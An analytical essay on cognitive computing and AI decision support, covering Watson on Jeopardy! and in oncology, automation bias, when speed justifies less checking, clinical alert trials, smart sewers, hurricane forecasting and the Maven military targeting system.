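# Real-time decision support by cognitive computing and the risks of relying on it

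## What cognitive computing is and what it was meant to do for decisions

Cognitive computing is a loose label for computer systems that learn from mixed data (text, images, sensor readings), handle ordinary language, and give people advice with a stated degree of confidence. IBM made the phrase popular in the 2010s. Most products that carried it were decision-support systems, meaning software that provides information, or ranks or recommends options, while a person formally makes the decision. That person might be a doctor choosing a treatment or an official deciding whether to evacuate a district. Backers promised that people would decide faster and better using a machine that could search far more material than anyone can read. Since before the label existed, people have worried that users rely on such machines too much, following them when they are wrong and no longer looking for what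 they fail to flag.

### From a military research programme to a product name

Histories of cognitive computing usually begin with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA (2002) announced an initiative on "cognitive systems", machines that would reason, learn from experience, explain themselves and cope with surprises. The main motive was the difficulty of managing computers, rather than helping people decide. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002), who headed the office in charge, complained that computers had grown so large and complex that people could barely understand or maintain them. They hoped that a machine with some model of its own workings could look after itself. Advising people was part of the office's first project, which proposed "associate" systems that would work alongside one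 person for years and learn from the experience. One of their examples was a "commander's associate" that would anticipate a battlefield commander's needs and take over administrative chores.

By 2008, supporting decisions had become a central aim of cognitive computing. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (February 2008) lists, under the budget line "Cognitive Computing Systems", a project meant to help commanders take "faster, better informed, and more highly coordinated actions" than their enemies.

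IBM brought the idea to public attention with Watson, a question-answering system that beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in February 2011. IBM began calling Watson the first cognitive system. In a 2013 Scientific American interview, *Will IBM's Watson Usher in a New Era of Cognitive Computing?*, John Kelly, the director of IBM Research, said that when data is very large and messy, people often want information that will help them decide rather than a precise answer.

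Cognitive computing had no agreed definition in 2014, when a working group from eighteen organisations, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, tried to write one. The group admitted in KMWorld's *Cognitive computing* that "everyone talks about it, but no one can define it". Under its definition, a cognitive system must adapt as information and goals change, in real time or close to it. It must interact easily with its users, remember earlier steps, ask questions when a problem is ambiguous, and take account of context such as time, place, task and regulations. Where the evidence conflicts, it should suggest the answer that is "best" rather than "right". The group conceded that hardly any existing product did all of this. Most of its members came from companies that sold products or services, and two of those companies sponsored the work, with additional support from IBM.

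Kelly gave the fullest statement of the proposal in 2015, in an IBM white paper and a shorter version for the Computing Research Association. The shorter version, *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, contrasts older "deterministic" computers, which return a fixed answer to a given input, with "probabilistic" cognitive systems, which produce hypotheses, arguments and recommendations that may be wrong. Cognitive systems could also use "unstructured" data, which does not fit the rows and columns of a database and which Kelly put at 80 per cent of the world's data. Their purpose was to extend human judgement, and Kelly wrote that "none of this involves either sentience or autonomy on the part of machines."

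IBM made the same pitch to governments that November in *Mission*, a report for public officials. It said cognitive systems could find patterns "in near-real time from multiple data streams", for instance to help public safety agencies spot threats. Current systems, IBM wrote, act as advisers that suggest options to people "who ultimately make the final decisions". IBM acknowledged that accuracy improves as a system learns but "will never reach 100 percent", and advised buyers to explain this to their staff early. The report also drew on a survey of 100 government executives, in which everyone familiar with cognitive computing intended to invest in it. The survey result measured enthusiasm for the technology and did not show whether it had improved anyone's decisions.

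Cognitive computing never had a settled definition. *Semantic, Cognitive, and Perceptual Computing* (Sheth, Anantharam and Henson, 2015) took its definition from DARPA's 2002 announcement, although that announcement used the term "cognitive systems". Some engineers use "cognitive computing" for chips that imitate the wiring of the brain, which is a different subject. There was also disagreement about autonomy, which bears directly on decisions. Kelly ruled it out, while the 2014 working group allowed that a cognitive system might act "virtually autonomously in many problem-solving situations". A vendor offering cognitive computing could therefore have meant a system to advise the person making a decision or one to replace them.

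Few vendors now market their products primarily as "cognitive computing", but assistants built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate more text, serve the same purpose. These assistants take in mixed documents and images, hold a conversation and recommend what to do. Military platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which combines many streams of data for commanders, have a similar purpose.

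### How Watson scored its answers

A contestant on *Jeopardy!* has about three seconds to decide whether to press the buzzer, and loses money for a wrong answer. A program that plays the game therefore has to find an answer and estimate whether it is good enough to bet on. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson did both.

Watson first parsed the clue and worked out what type of thing the answer had to be. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. It generated several hundred candidate answers because it could not later choose an answer it had missed at this stage. In the team's tests, the top 250 candidates included the correct answer for about 85 per cent of questions. A filter that needed little computation cut the candidates to roughly 100. Watson then searched again for each of these, adding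 the candidate to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence it found.

The design depended on the scorers looking at different things. One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one of the passages Watson found said that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts matching words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, but one that compares grammatical structure puts Nixon ahead because he received the pardon. Another question asked which country shares Chile's longest land border. Plain search scores favoured Bolivia, since a border dispute had put Chile and Bolivia in the news together, but evidence from geography and from more reliable sources favoured Argentina, the correct answer. Watson's developers could display these scores side by side as an "evidence profile" to see why one candidate ranked above another.

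The last step combined the scores into a single ranking with a probability attached. The developers had run the system on about 25,000 old clues with known answers and used the results to fit a statistical model that weighted each kind of evidence. The whole process took two hours per question on one processor, but only three to five seconds when spread over 2,500 cores.

The probability mattered because it could show which answers to trust. Ferrucci and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that have the same knowledge and each get 40 per cent of all questions right. The first has no useful measure of which answers are good, so it is right 40 per cent of the time however few questions it answers. The second has confidence scores that perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it answers only the half with the highest scores, 80 per cent of those answers are correct,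 so only the second program is worth consulting. On real clues, Watson reached about 85 per cent precision while attempting 70 per cent of the questions. An earlier IBM program had managed 47 per cent on the 5 per cent of clues where its confidence was highest, and 13 per cent overall.

The televised match showed the other use of a probability, which is to guide betting. In a final round that required every player to answer, Watson gave Toronto as a city in the United States, with a confidence of 14 per cent. The answer was absurd, but Watson lost little because it had staked only $947. Bets like this need calibrated probabilities, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. An assistant built on a language model usually answers in fluent prose without a confidence figure, so its user has less information for judging the answer than Watson's betting program had.

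### Watson in cancer care

After the quiz, IBM moved into medicine. In 2012 it agreed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train a version of Watson that would recommend treatments, which it later sold as Watson for Oncology. In the Scientific American interview, Kelly said that trainers were teaching Watson about cancer by giving it difficult cases "where the treatment and outcome are known" and checking what it proposed, which sounded much like its *Jeopardy!* training.

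The product that reached hospitals rested on less evidence. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented in June and July 2017. The slides listed the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had invented the patients. One or two doctors trained the software for each type of cancer, so its advice followed their preferences and sometimes departed from widely used national guidelines. In one example, it recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage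 and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

Fortune (2018) reported that no patient was harmed. STAT reported only that the documents contain no mention of harm, and internal slides about a product's faults would not be expected to include a careful count of harmed patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding patient was part of a system test and not a real person.

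The cancer centre also defended the invented cases, arguing that standards of care change quickly and that old patient records would teach the system outdated medicine. That is reasonable, but a developer who doesn't rely on real outcomes needs other evidence that the advice is good, and the evidence for Watson was poor. IBM and its partners had published studies of "concordance", which count how often Watson recommended what the oncologists recommended. In his own slides, Norden described these studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

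Concordance is an odd target because a system that always agrees with the doctor can save time but cannot correct a mistake. Disagreement is useful only if the system is right and the doctor can tell. Vincent The, who worked at a Dutch company introducing the software to hospitals, told STAT that the company cared instead about "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

IBM replied that it had issued 11 software releases in a year, that the product now covered 13 cancers, and that 230 hospitals used it. In 2015, IBM had presented the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas to governments as its showcase, but the center later gave up its own Watson project. In 2022, IBM announced the sale of the Watson Health business.

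Watson's developers had thousands of quiz questions, each with one agreed answer, but for cancer treatment they had only a few hundred made-up cases per disease, and specialists do not always agree. Sheth and colleagues had remarked in 2015 that IBM was extending Watson's approach to medicine, "albeit, not the technology", and hospitals that bought Watson because of its television victory were largely buying the name rather than the system that had won. A machine may still be able to give good advice on cancer, but even spectacular success in one field is weak evidence about another where nobody has checked the answers.

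### Four jobs a machine can take over

On television Watson pressed the buzzer itself, whereas in a clinic it advised a person, who had to decide what to do. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, proposed separating four jobs that a machine can do: gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision, and act. A designer can automate each job to a greater or lesser degree.

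For a duty officer in a town beside a rising river, a machine that only gathers information puts river gauge readings, rain radar and calls from residents on one screen. The officer still has to work out what they mean, how bad the flood will be and what to do.

If the machine also does the analysis, it might forecast a 70 per cent chance that water will top the embankment by four in the morning. The officer no longer estimates the flood but still has to decide how to respond, and can weigh things that are not in the data, such as a care home whose residents would need hours to move.

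At the next step, the machine recommends evacuating the two streets nearest the water. The officer's task is now to approve or refuse. The officer may never consider options the machine leaves out, such as using sandbags or waiting half an hour for the next gauge reading. The recommendation also depends on a judgement about how many needless evacuations are worth one avoided drowning, which somebody made long before the rain started, perhaps without noticing.

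If the machine also acts, it sends the evacuation order to every phone in those streets. The officer can stop it if they are watching and there is time.

The backers of cognitive computing mostly had the third job in mind. IBM described its systems as advisers, which in principle leave the decision to a person. How much of the decision that person makes in practice depends on what they do with the advice. Watson's record on *Jeopardy!* does not show how people use its advice, because it played the game without advising anyone.

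### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists began studying it in aircraft cockpits well before anyone sold a cognitive system. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a system's advice when the advice is wrong. For example, an officer might evacuate the wrong streets because the system recommended it, even though a gauge on the next screen shows the water rising elsewhere. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a sensor fails, no alarm sounds, and nobody checks the river.

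Three related terms are easy to confuse with these. Complacency is a slackening of attention, as when an operator stops checking a machine that has always worked. Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected, and researchers generally use the word for a pattern across many decisions. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have accepted. An officer who ignores a real flood alarm after five false ones has under-relied on the system. Remedies for over-reliance can easily worsen under-reliance, and vice versa, so a buyer who hears only that staff "trust the system" has learned very little.

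The distinction between commission and omission errors comes from research led by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, and its best-known test is a flight simulation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The researchers made the computer very reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help, and that the aided students' response rates were far below those of the students who relied on the flight instruments alone.

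The aided students did worse even though they had the same instruments as the others, plus the aid. They probably relied on the aid instead of checking the instruments, because watching for an alert is less work than watching a row of gauges and usually works just as well.

*Automation*, a report on research that likewise gave the same events to people with and without an aid, adds two findings. First, people with the aid missed events that others caught without it. A missed event alone does not show that the aid was at fault, since people in general miss things, but this difference points to the aid as the cause. The report concludes that a general tendency towards complacency does not explain the omission errors. Commission errors cannot be compared in quite the same way, since a person without an aid has no wrong advice to follow. Second, people with the aid did modestly better on the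 events where it made no mistake.

So an aid of this kind often brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss, and its value depends on the size and frequency of each. Suppose it handles a share *p* of events correctly, raises people's success rate by *g* on those events, and lowers it by *l* on the rest. It helps on balance only if *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*. With invented figures of 2 percentage points gained and 40 lost, the aid has to be right on more than about 95 per cent of events to help on balance. This calculation treats every event as equally serious, so the aid would have to be right more often if it tends to fail on the rare and dangerous ones.

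Students in a basic simulator are not airline pilots, and a cockpit monitor from the 1990s is much simpler than Watson or a language model. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives little sign that the bias has faded as people became used to computers. The report treats automation bias as a present risk to people's autonomy and cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages it. Researchers have since studied this concern in trials that give professionals deliberately wrong advice.

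## Deciding whether a decision should be made faster

Whether an aid is worth having also depends on time. A system that is wrong slightly more often than a careful person may still be the better choice if it answers in a second and the person needs an hour. In other jobs, waiting an hour does almost no harm, so the faster answer doesn't make up for the extra errors. Before comparing products, a buyer should work out how much harm a delay or an error would do, whether anyone can undo the action, and how soon anyone would learn that it was wrong.

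### Weighing delay against error

In an invented example, a manager can act at once on a system's recommendation or spend an hour checking it first. The manager acts wrongly 10 per cent of the time without the check and 4 per cent of the time with it. The hour's delay does 2 units of harm. A unit could be a thousand pounds or a day of illness, as long as the harm from errors is measured in the same unit.

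If an error costs 50, acting at once costs 5 units on average (10 per cent of 50). Checking first costs 2 for the delay and another 2 for the errors that remain, or 4 in all. The check saves 3 units of error for 2 units of delay, so it is worth making. If an error costs only 20, the check saves 1.2 units and still costs 2, and the manager should act at once. In general, if *D* is the cost of the delay, *E* the cost of an error, and *a* and *b* the chances of error without and with the check, checking pays when

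(*a* − *b*) × *E* > *D*

With the figures above, the answer changes when an error costs about 33. Few buyers can say exactly what an error costs, but many can tell whether the cost is well above or well below a threshold like that.

An error does less harm if people can undo the action. Suppose the loss is 50 when the error stands but only 5 when someone reverses it in time, which happens four times in five. The average loss per error is then 14, so checking first reduces the expected loss by only 0.84, and acting at once is clearly better.

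That result depends on somebody noticing mistakes, and on how quickly they do, because a system tends to repeat them. A faulty rule that spoils ten decisions a day harms ten people if someone spots it the next morning, and about 3,650 if nobody spots it for a year. Where outcomes are never reported back, nobody can estimate the 10 and 4 per cent. IBM had this problem with Watson for Oncology, whose invented patients had no outcomes to report.

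A vendor who promises faster decisions may mean that the system spots problems sooner or does an hour's checking in a minute, and neither has to add errors. But the system might also save the hour because nobody checks, which lets more errors through. Even when someone does check, automation bias can lead them to approve most of what is on the screen, so the organisation still spends the hour and gets something close to the 10 per cent error rate. Advice does not always save time either. In one trial with simulated consultations, it made the visits longer.

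### Earlier treatment in hospitals

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on the effects of faster decisions, because researchers can randomly assign patients to a decision-support system and medical records include the time treatment began. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill quickly, so doctors try to recognise it early and give antibiotics promptly, but its early signs resemble those of milder illnesses.

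*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. For about half of them, when a model detected possible sepsis, staff saw a flag in the electronic record and the department's pharmacist got a message. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arriving, against 3.0 hours for the others. They also had more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks (a median of 24.1 against 22.5), and doctors did not use more antibiotics or fluids overall. However, the trial covered one hospital over five months, and because the flag and the message came together, it can't show how much of the gain was due to the pharmacist.

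A trial in Thailand found a much smaller time saving. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a review of nine systems that hospitals and clinics had tested on live decisions. Emergency staff saw a machine-learning alert on a shared display during some shifts and relied on a conventional rule-based alert during others. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4 per cent got antibiotics within an hour with the machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1 per cent with the rule-based one. The median wait fell from 50 minutes to 46.

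The Thai hospital was already treating half its patients within 50 minutes, so there was little time left to save. The two trials timed treatment from slightly different starting points, but the comparison still shows why a buyer should measure the current delay before paying to shorten it.

When researchers pool such trials, the average saving is small. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) covers seven randomised trials of sepsis alerts of any type. In the four that reported time to antibiotics, alerts brought treatment forward by an average of 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, with a margin of error from 26 minutes faster to 17 minutes slower. This average combines systems of varying quality and hospitals of varying speed, so it does not contradict the Cleveland result, but it suggests that 42 minutes is a good outcome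 rather than the usual one.

Earlier treatment also has drawbacks. In *From AUC to Action*, a letter to a medical journal, emergency physician Kshatri (2026) warned that earlier antibiotics are not always better, because an alert can lead doctors to treat people who have no infection. False alarms also take up the time of the staff the alert was meant to help.

### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

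It is harder to show that alerts reduce deaths. Hospital Healthcare Europe reported that deaths in hospital did not differ significantly between the groups in the Cleveland trial. Across the seven trials that Ein Alshaeba and colleagues pooled, the odds of death were 16 per cent lower with an alert, but the data were consistent with anything from 40 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration. For systems built on predictive models, they estimated that the odds of death were 22 per cent higher than with ordinary care, with a range from 39 per cent lower to more than double. They had very low confidence in that figure and warned against reading it as proof that the systems do not work. The trials are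 too few and too small to show whether these systems raise or lower the risk of death.

Another difficulty with the largest sepsis trial is that its raw and adjusted results differ. Five Saudi hospitals turned on an electronic alert ward by ward, in random order, and researchers followed 60,055 patients. The alert used a simple rule about breathing, blood pressure and mental state rather than a model learned from data. According to the appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2 per cent of patients died in hospital within 90 days with the alert visible and 3.1 per cent with it hidden. After adjusting for ward and date, however, the researchers estimated that the alert had cut the risk of death by 15 per cent.

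The results clearly needed some adjustment, because the wards with visible alerts came later in the trial, which ran into the pandemic. On admission, 11.8 per cent of their patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2 per cent of the others. But the whole benefit then depends on the statistical model having correctly allowed for those changes. The adjusted results also included harms. Patients on wards with visible alerts had 30 per cent higher odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, and 20 per cent higher odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney treatment. However, drug-resistant bacteria were less common.

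The best randomised evidence of lives saved in the review by Taj and colleagues comes from a Taiwanese trial that was not about sepsis. A model analysed the heart tracings of 15,965 patients and, for half of them, warned the responsible doctor if the patient seemed likely to die soon. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of that half had died, against 4.3 per cent of the rest, or about seven fewer deaths per thousand patients. The benefit was concentrated among patients whom the model rated high-risk. Taj and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but it seems more like a strength, since those were the patients whose doctors were warned.

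A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found a larger difference but had a weaker design. It examined DeepCARS, a system that uses four routine measurements, such as heart rate, to estimate the risk that a patient's heart will stop within 24 hours. Over a year at one hospital, the system raised an alert in 2,906 admissions. Cardiac arrest on the ward followed in 1.06 per cent of the admissions where staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, compared with 2.07 per cent of those where they did not.

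The study compares patients whose alerts were answered with patients whose alerts were not, so it cannot show what would have happened without the system. The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many of the patients with unanswered alerts had come in when fewer staff were around. The unanswered group was also older and sicker on admission, although slightly less sick on one standard score when the alert fired. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone reached the bed may have been counted as unanswered, which would make answering alerts look more effective than it was. Park and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences, but they lacked data on the patients' other illnesses. The comparison is based on 46 cardiac arrests, and some of the researchers worked for VUNO, the company that makes the system.

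The same flaw affects a well-known American study of a sepsis alert. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. Kshatri points out that clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the patient's condition already makes clear what to do.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, made a better comparison for DeepCARS, using 164,761 admissions to three smaller Korean hospitals before and after the system arrived. After adjusting for age and illness, they found 21 per cent fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15 per cent fewer deaths. They could not show that staff had acted faster, because although critical care came about 16 hours sooner after an alert and stronger antibiotics about 2.6 hours sooner, both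 differences could have been due to chance. Other changes at the hospitals over the three and a half years could also have contributed to the results. When the researchers matched patients by calendar year, the fall in deaths was still statistically significant, but the fall in cardiac arrests was not.

A randomised trial should settle more of this. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which four Korean hospitals switched to DeepCARS in random order. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the researchers, who again include VUNO staff, expect the main results in 2027.

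A hospital can reasonably expect a good alert to get some patients treated sooner, especially if treatment is currently slow and someone is assigned to respond. It cannot yet count on fewer deaths. Taj and colleagues similarly rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for better care processes and low for better outcomes.

### Sewers and hurricanes

IBM cited the sewers of South Bend, Indiana, as an example of cognitive computing in government. They carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, and in storms they used to spill into the St Joseph River. Tim Paydos, an IBM vice-president, presented the case to officials in 2016 at a Florida conference that IBM helped sponsor. Government Technology's *3 Ways Cognitive Computing Can Be Good for Government* reported that the city had found better routes for its wastewater and avoided a $120 million overhaul.

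The system is real, and its design suits the job because rain falls unevenly across a city, so one sewer may be about to overflow while another has room to spare. A webinar by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) explains that sensors track the levels and valves give space in the large collecting pipe to the sewers that need it most. EPA elsewhere compares this to a commodities market in which the parts of the network trade capacity in real time. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Smart sewer technology leads to nearly $450 million in savings*, university researchers designed the system with the city and the company EmNet.

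The machine here does all four jobs, including acting. This is sensible by the delay-against-error test, because a pipe can fill while an engineer is still studying the map, and a valve opened by mistake can be closed again. The sensors show within minutes whether the level is falling. The International Water Association notes that operators can also override the system at any time.

How much the city gained is less certain. The association reports that the volume of overflow fell by more than 70 per cent, and Xylem, which sells the system, reports 80 per cent. Xylem estimates that the city saved $400 million, the university nearly $450 million and the association $500 million, all far above IBM's $120 million. These savings are the difference between what the city has spent or will spend and what an earlier plan would have cost. South Bend had first promised federal regulators more than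 $700 million of work. In 2021, by Xylem's account, the regulators accepted a plan that needed 60 per cent less, which would save about $420 million. The larger estimates are therefore consistent, but they come largely from organisations that built or sold the system. The regulators' agreement is better evidence than any of the totals, because the regulators had no product to sell.

With hurricanes, AI gains time by providing accurate forecasts earlier. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by up to 30 per cent at five days ahead. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens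 hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

A better forecast does not have to lead to a faster decision. An emergency manager can use that extra day to order an evacuation a day earlier with the same confidence as before, or can give the order at the usual time with a better idea of where the storm will land, and so move fewer people needlessly. The second may often be better, since an evacuation is expensive and hard to call off once the roads are full.

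The center's forecasters count the model among their best tools, yet their own forecasts of storms' paths were less accurate than the model's. If they received its output in time, they would have done better on average by copying it. In that case they relied on the model too little, which people worry about less than relying on it too much. However, these results cover only part of a season, which is a small sample, and the model that is best on average can still be badly wrong about a particular storm.

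The model only matched the official forecasts on storm strength. Besides predicting a storm's path, forecasters have to judge how far the sea will rise along each stretch of coast and how much rain will fall inland, decide when to issue a warning, and explain it to local officials. They also try to keep the forecast from swinging back and forth every few hours, which can make it less accurate but helps people who are deciding whether to leave. A score for the storm's path measures none of these tasks, so the 30 per cent is little evidence of whether a government could do without forecasters.

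### Customer service

Companies often announce that AI has made their decisions faster, usually based on their own measurements. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the academic economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides better evidence. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company that gradually introduced an assistant built on a language model. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, change or ignore. The gradual introduction let the economists compare agents who had the assistant with others who did not yet have it.

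Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. A manager who looked only at the average would miss that loss of quality. It may still be worth accepting in a job like this one, where a poor answer does modest harm and the customer is likely to complain straight away, but much less so in a job where nobody hears about the mistakes.

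### Which decisions gain from speed

Faster decisions help most where delay does damage within minutes and people can quickly notice and easily reverse mistakes. Valve control in a sewer fits this description, as does much of the second-by-second balancing of an electricity grid. In such work, requiring a person to approve every step may do more harm through delay than it prevents by catching mistakes.

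There is little reason to speed up a decision to stop someone's disability benefit. A few more days of payment cost the state little, whereas a wrong decision can make a family lose its home. The official may never learn of the mistake, because some people don't appeal. The same is usually true of choosing a long course of cancer treatment, since taking a few days to consult a second specialist seldom does much harm. Speed is a poor reason to buy a system for such decisions, though one that helps people examine cases more thoroughly may be well worth buying.

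The difficult decisions are those where both delay and error can do serious harm, such as treating suspected sepsis, evacuating a coast or firing a missile. Sometimes a decision can be split into a quick provisional step and a later final one. A bank can hold a suspicious payment within a second and leave a person to decide whether to close the account. A doctor can start antibiotics on a reasonable suspicion and stop them if the laboratory finds no infection. With a hurricane five days out, an official can put buses and shelter staff on standby, and order people to leave only when the forecast has narrowed or the time needed to clear the roads is about to run out. A missile strike cannot be reversed, so any checking has to come before it, despite the claims military suppliers make for speed.

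## Combining many data streams into one recommendation

Military suppliers attribute much of the speed they claim to data fusion, the combining of reports from several sources into one estimate of what is happening. The best-known example is the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and documents on one map, marks possible targets and suggests how to strike them. Each recommendation is the result of many processing steps, and a mistake in an early step can be very hard for the officer reading the recommendation to see.

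### The case for Maven

The fullest public account of the system, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and is largely favourable. It describes a military that collected far more than it could look at. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

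The sensors also produced data in incompatible formats, so analysts moved between terminals and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said in March 2026 that people had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and about 3 per cent analysing it. Even then, staff had to move each target by hand through eight or nine systems before anyone could strike it, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

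Maven does all of this in one program. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024 and has reportedly added many since. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that many consider the most efficient in American history. The corps did this with about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS estimates is ten times as many as was possible before.

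Supporters say the tools do more than save labour. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials believe strikes at this pace disable Iran's forces faster than Iran can rebuild them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the campaign, says the tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In principle, analysts who no longer have to gather data also have more time to ask whether a target is what it seems. An officer who can see troops, weapons and civilians on the same map should make fewer mistakes than one who works from printouts. This is a serious argument because scattered information also causes errors.

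But the figures all measure speed or staffing, not how often the targets were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", yet it gives no error rates for targeting with or without the system.

Cukor's percentage is also hard to reconcile with the staffing figure. If 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 people doing it full time. A cell of 20 can do at most a third of that, even if Maven relieves it of every other task. The comparison is rough, since Cukor was not talking about the Iraq cell in particular and many of its staff were probably not analysts. Still, it suggests that the software has taken over part of the analysis as well as the gathering. If so, the value of the saving depends on how well the software does that part.

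A large language model now does some of that analysis. Maven's older AI models recognise objects in images. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude, which it has since moved to replace. Staff can use a language model to question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. It also helps with administrative work, such as deciding which intelligence the US may share with allies. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. According to Klare, commanders can ask for targets of a particular kind, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike.

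Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, whereas The Decoder cites reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The difference may be partly one of wording, since a ranked list of points of interest is close to a target list.

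### From feeds to detections

The most common fault in collecting data streams is that one stops without anyone noticing. The map keeps showing the last positions it received, so nothing looks wrong. Large systems are especially vulnerable. If each of 179 sources worked 99 per cent of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only about 17 per cent of the time, and one or two would typically be down. If a whole group of objects stops moving at the same instant, a feed may have stopped. A more reliable sign is a drop in the number of records per hour from that source, which software can easily count.

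Next the software decides which records refer to the same person, vehicle or place. A strict matching rule will split one thing into several when agencies spell a name differently or give coordinates to different precision, while a loose rule will merge separate things, such as two neighbouring buildings. A vehicle split into two records tends to look like two vehicles that always travel together. Merged records contradict themselves, so that a man appears in two cities on the same afternoon, or one building seems to have both a fuel depot and a playground. When analysts see such a contradiction, they should suspect a matching error before looking for another explanation.

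The records also have to line up in time. Each one has the time of the event and the later time when the report reached the system. If the software sorts by arrival, an hour-old sighting that has just arrived will look current, and a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour will be 60 kilometres from where the map puts it. Objects that jump back and forth are a common symptom. An error of exactly three and a half hours over Iran almost certainly means somebody confused local time with Greenwich time.

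Records of buildings also go out of date as the buildings' uses change, though more slowly than records of lorries. A system needs a rule for how long each kind of record stays good (minutes for a lorry, perhaps a year for a building), and it should treat any record past its limit as something to investigate.

In Maven, image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, and a person is supposed to confirm the label. The few public accuracy figures are low. Air Force Times gives results published in 2024, in which Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in bad conditions, compared with 84 per cent overall for human analysts. The models have probably improved a good deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to the current system. The drop in bad conditions is a more lasting problem, because a model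 can fail whenever its input is unlike its training data, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points out.

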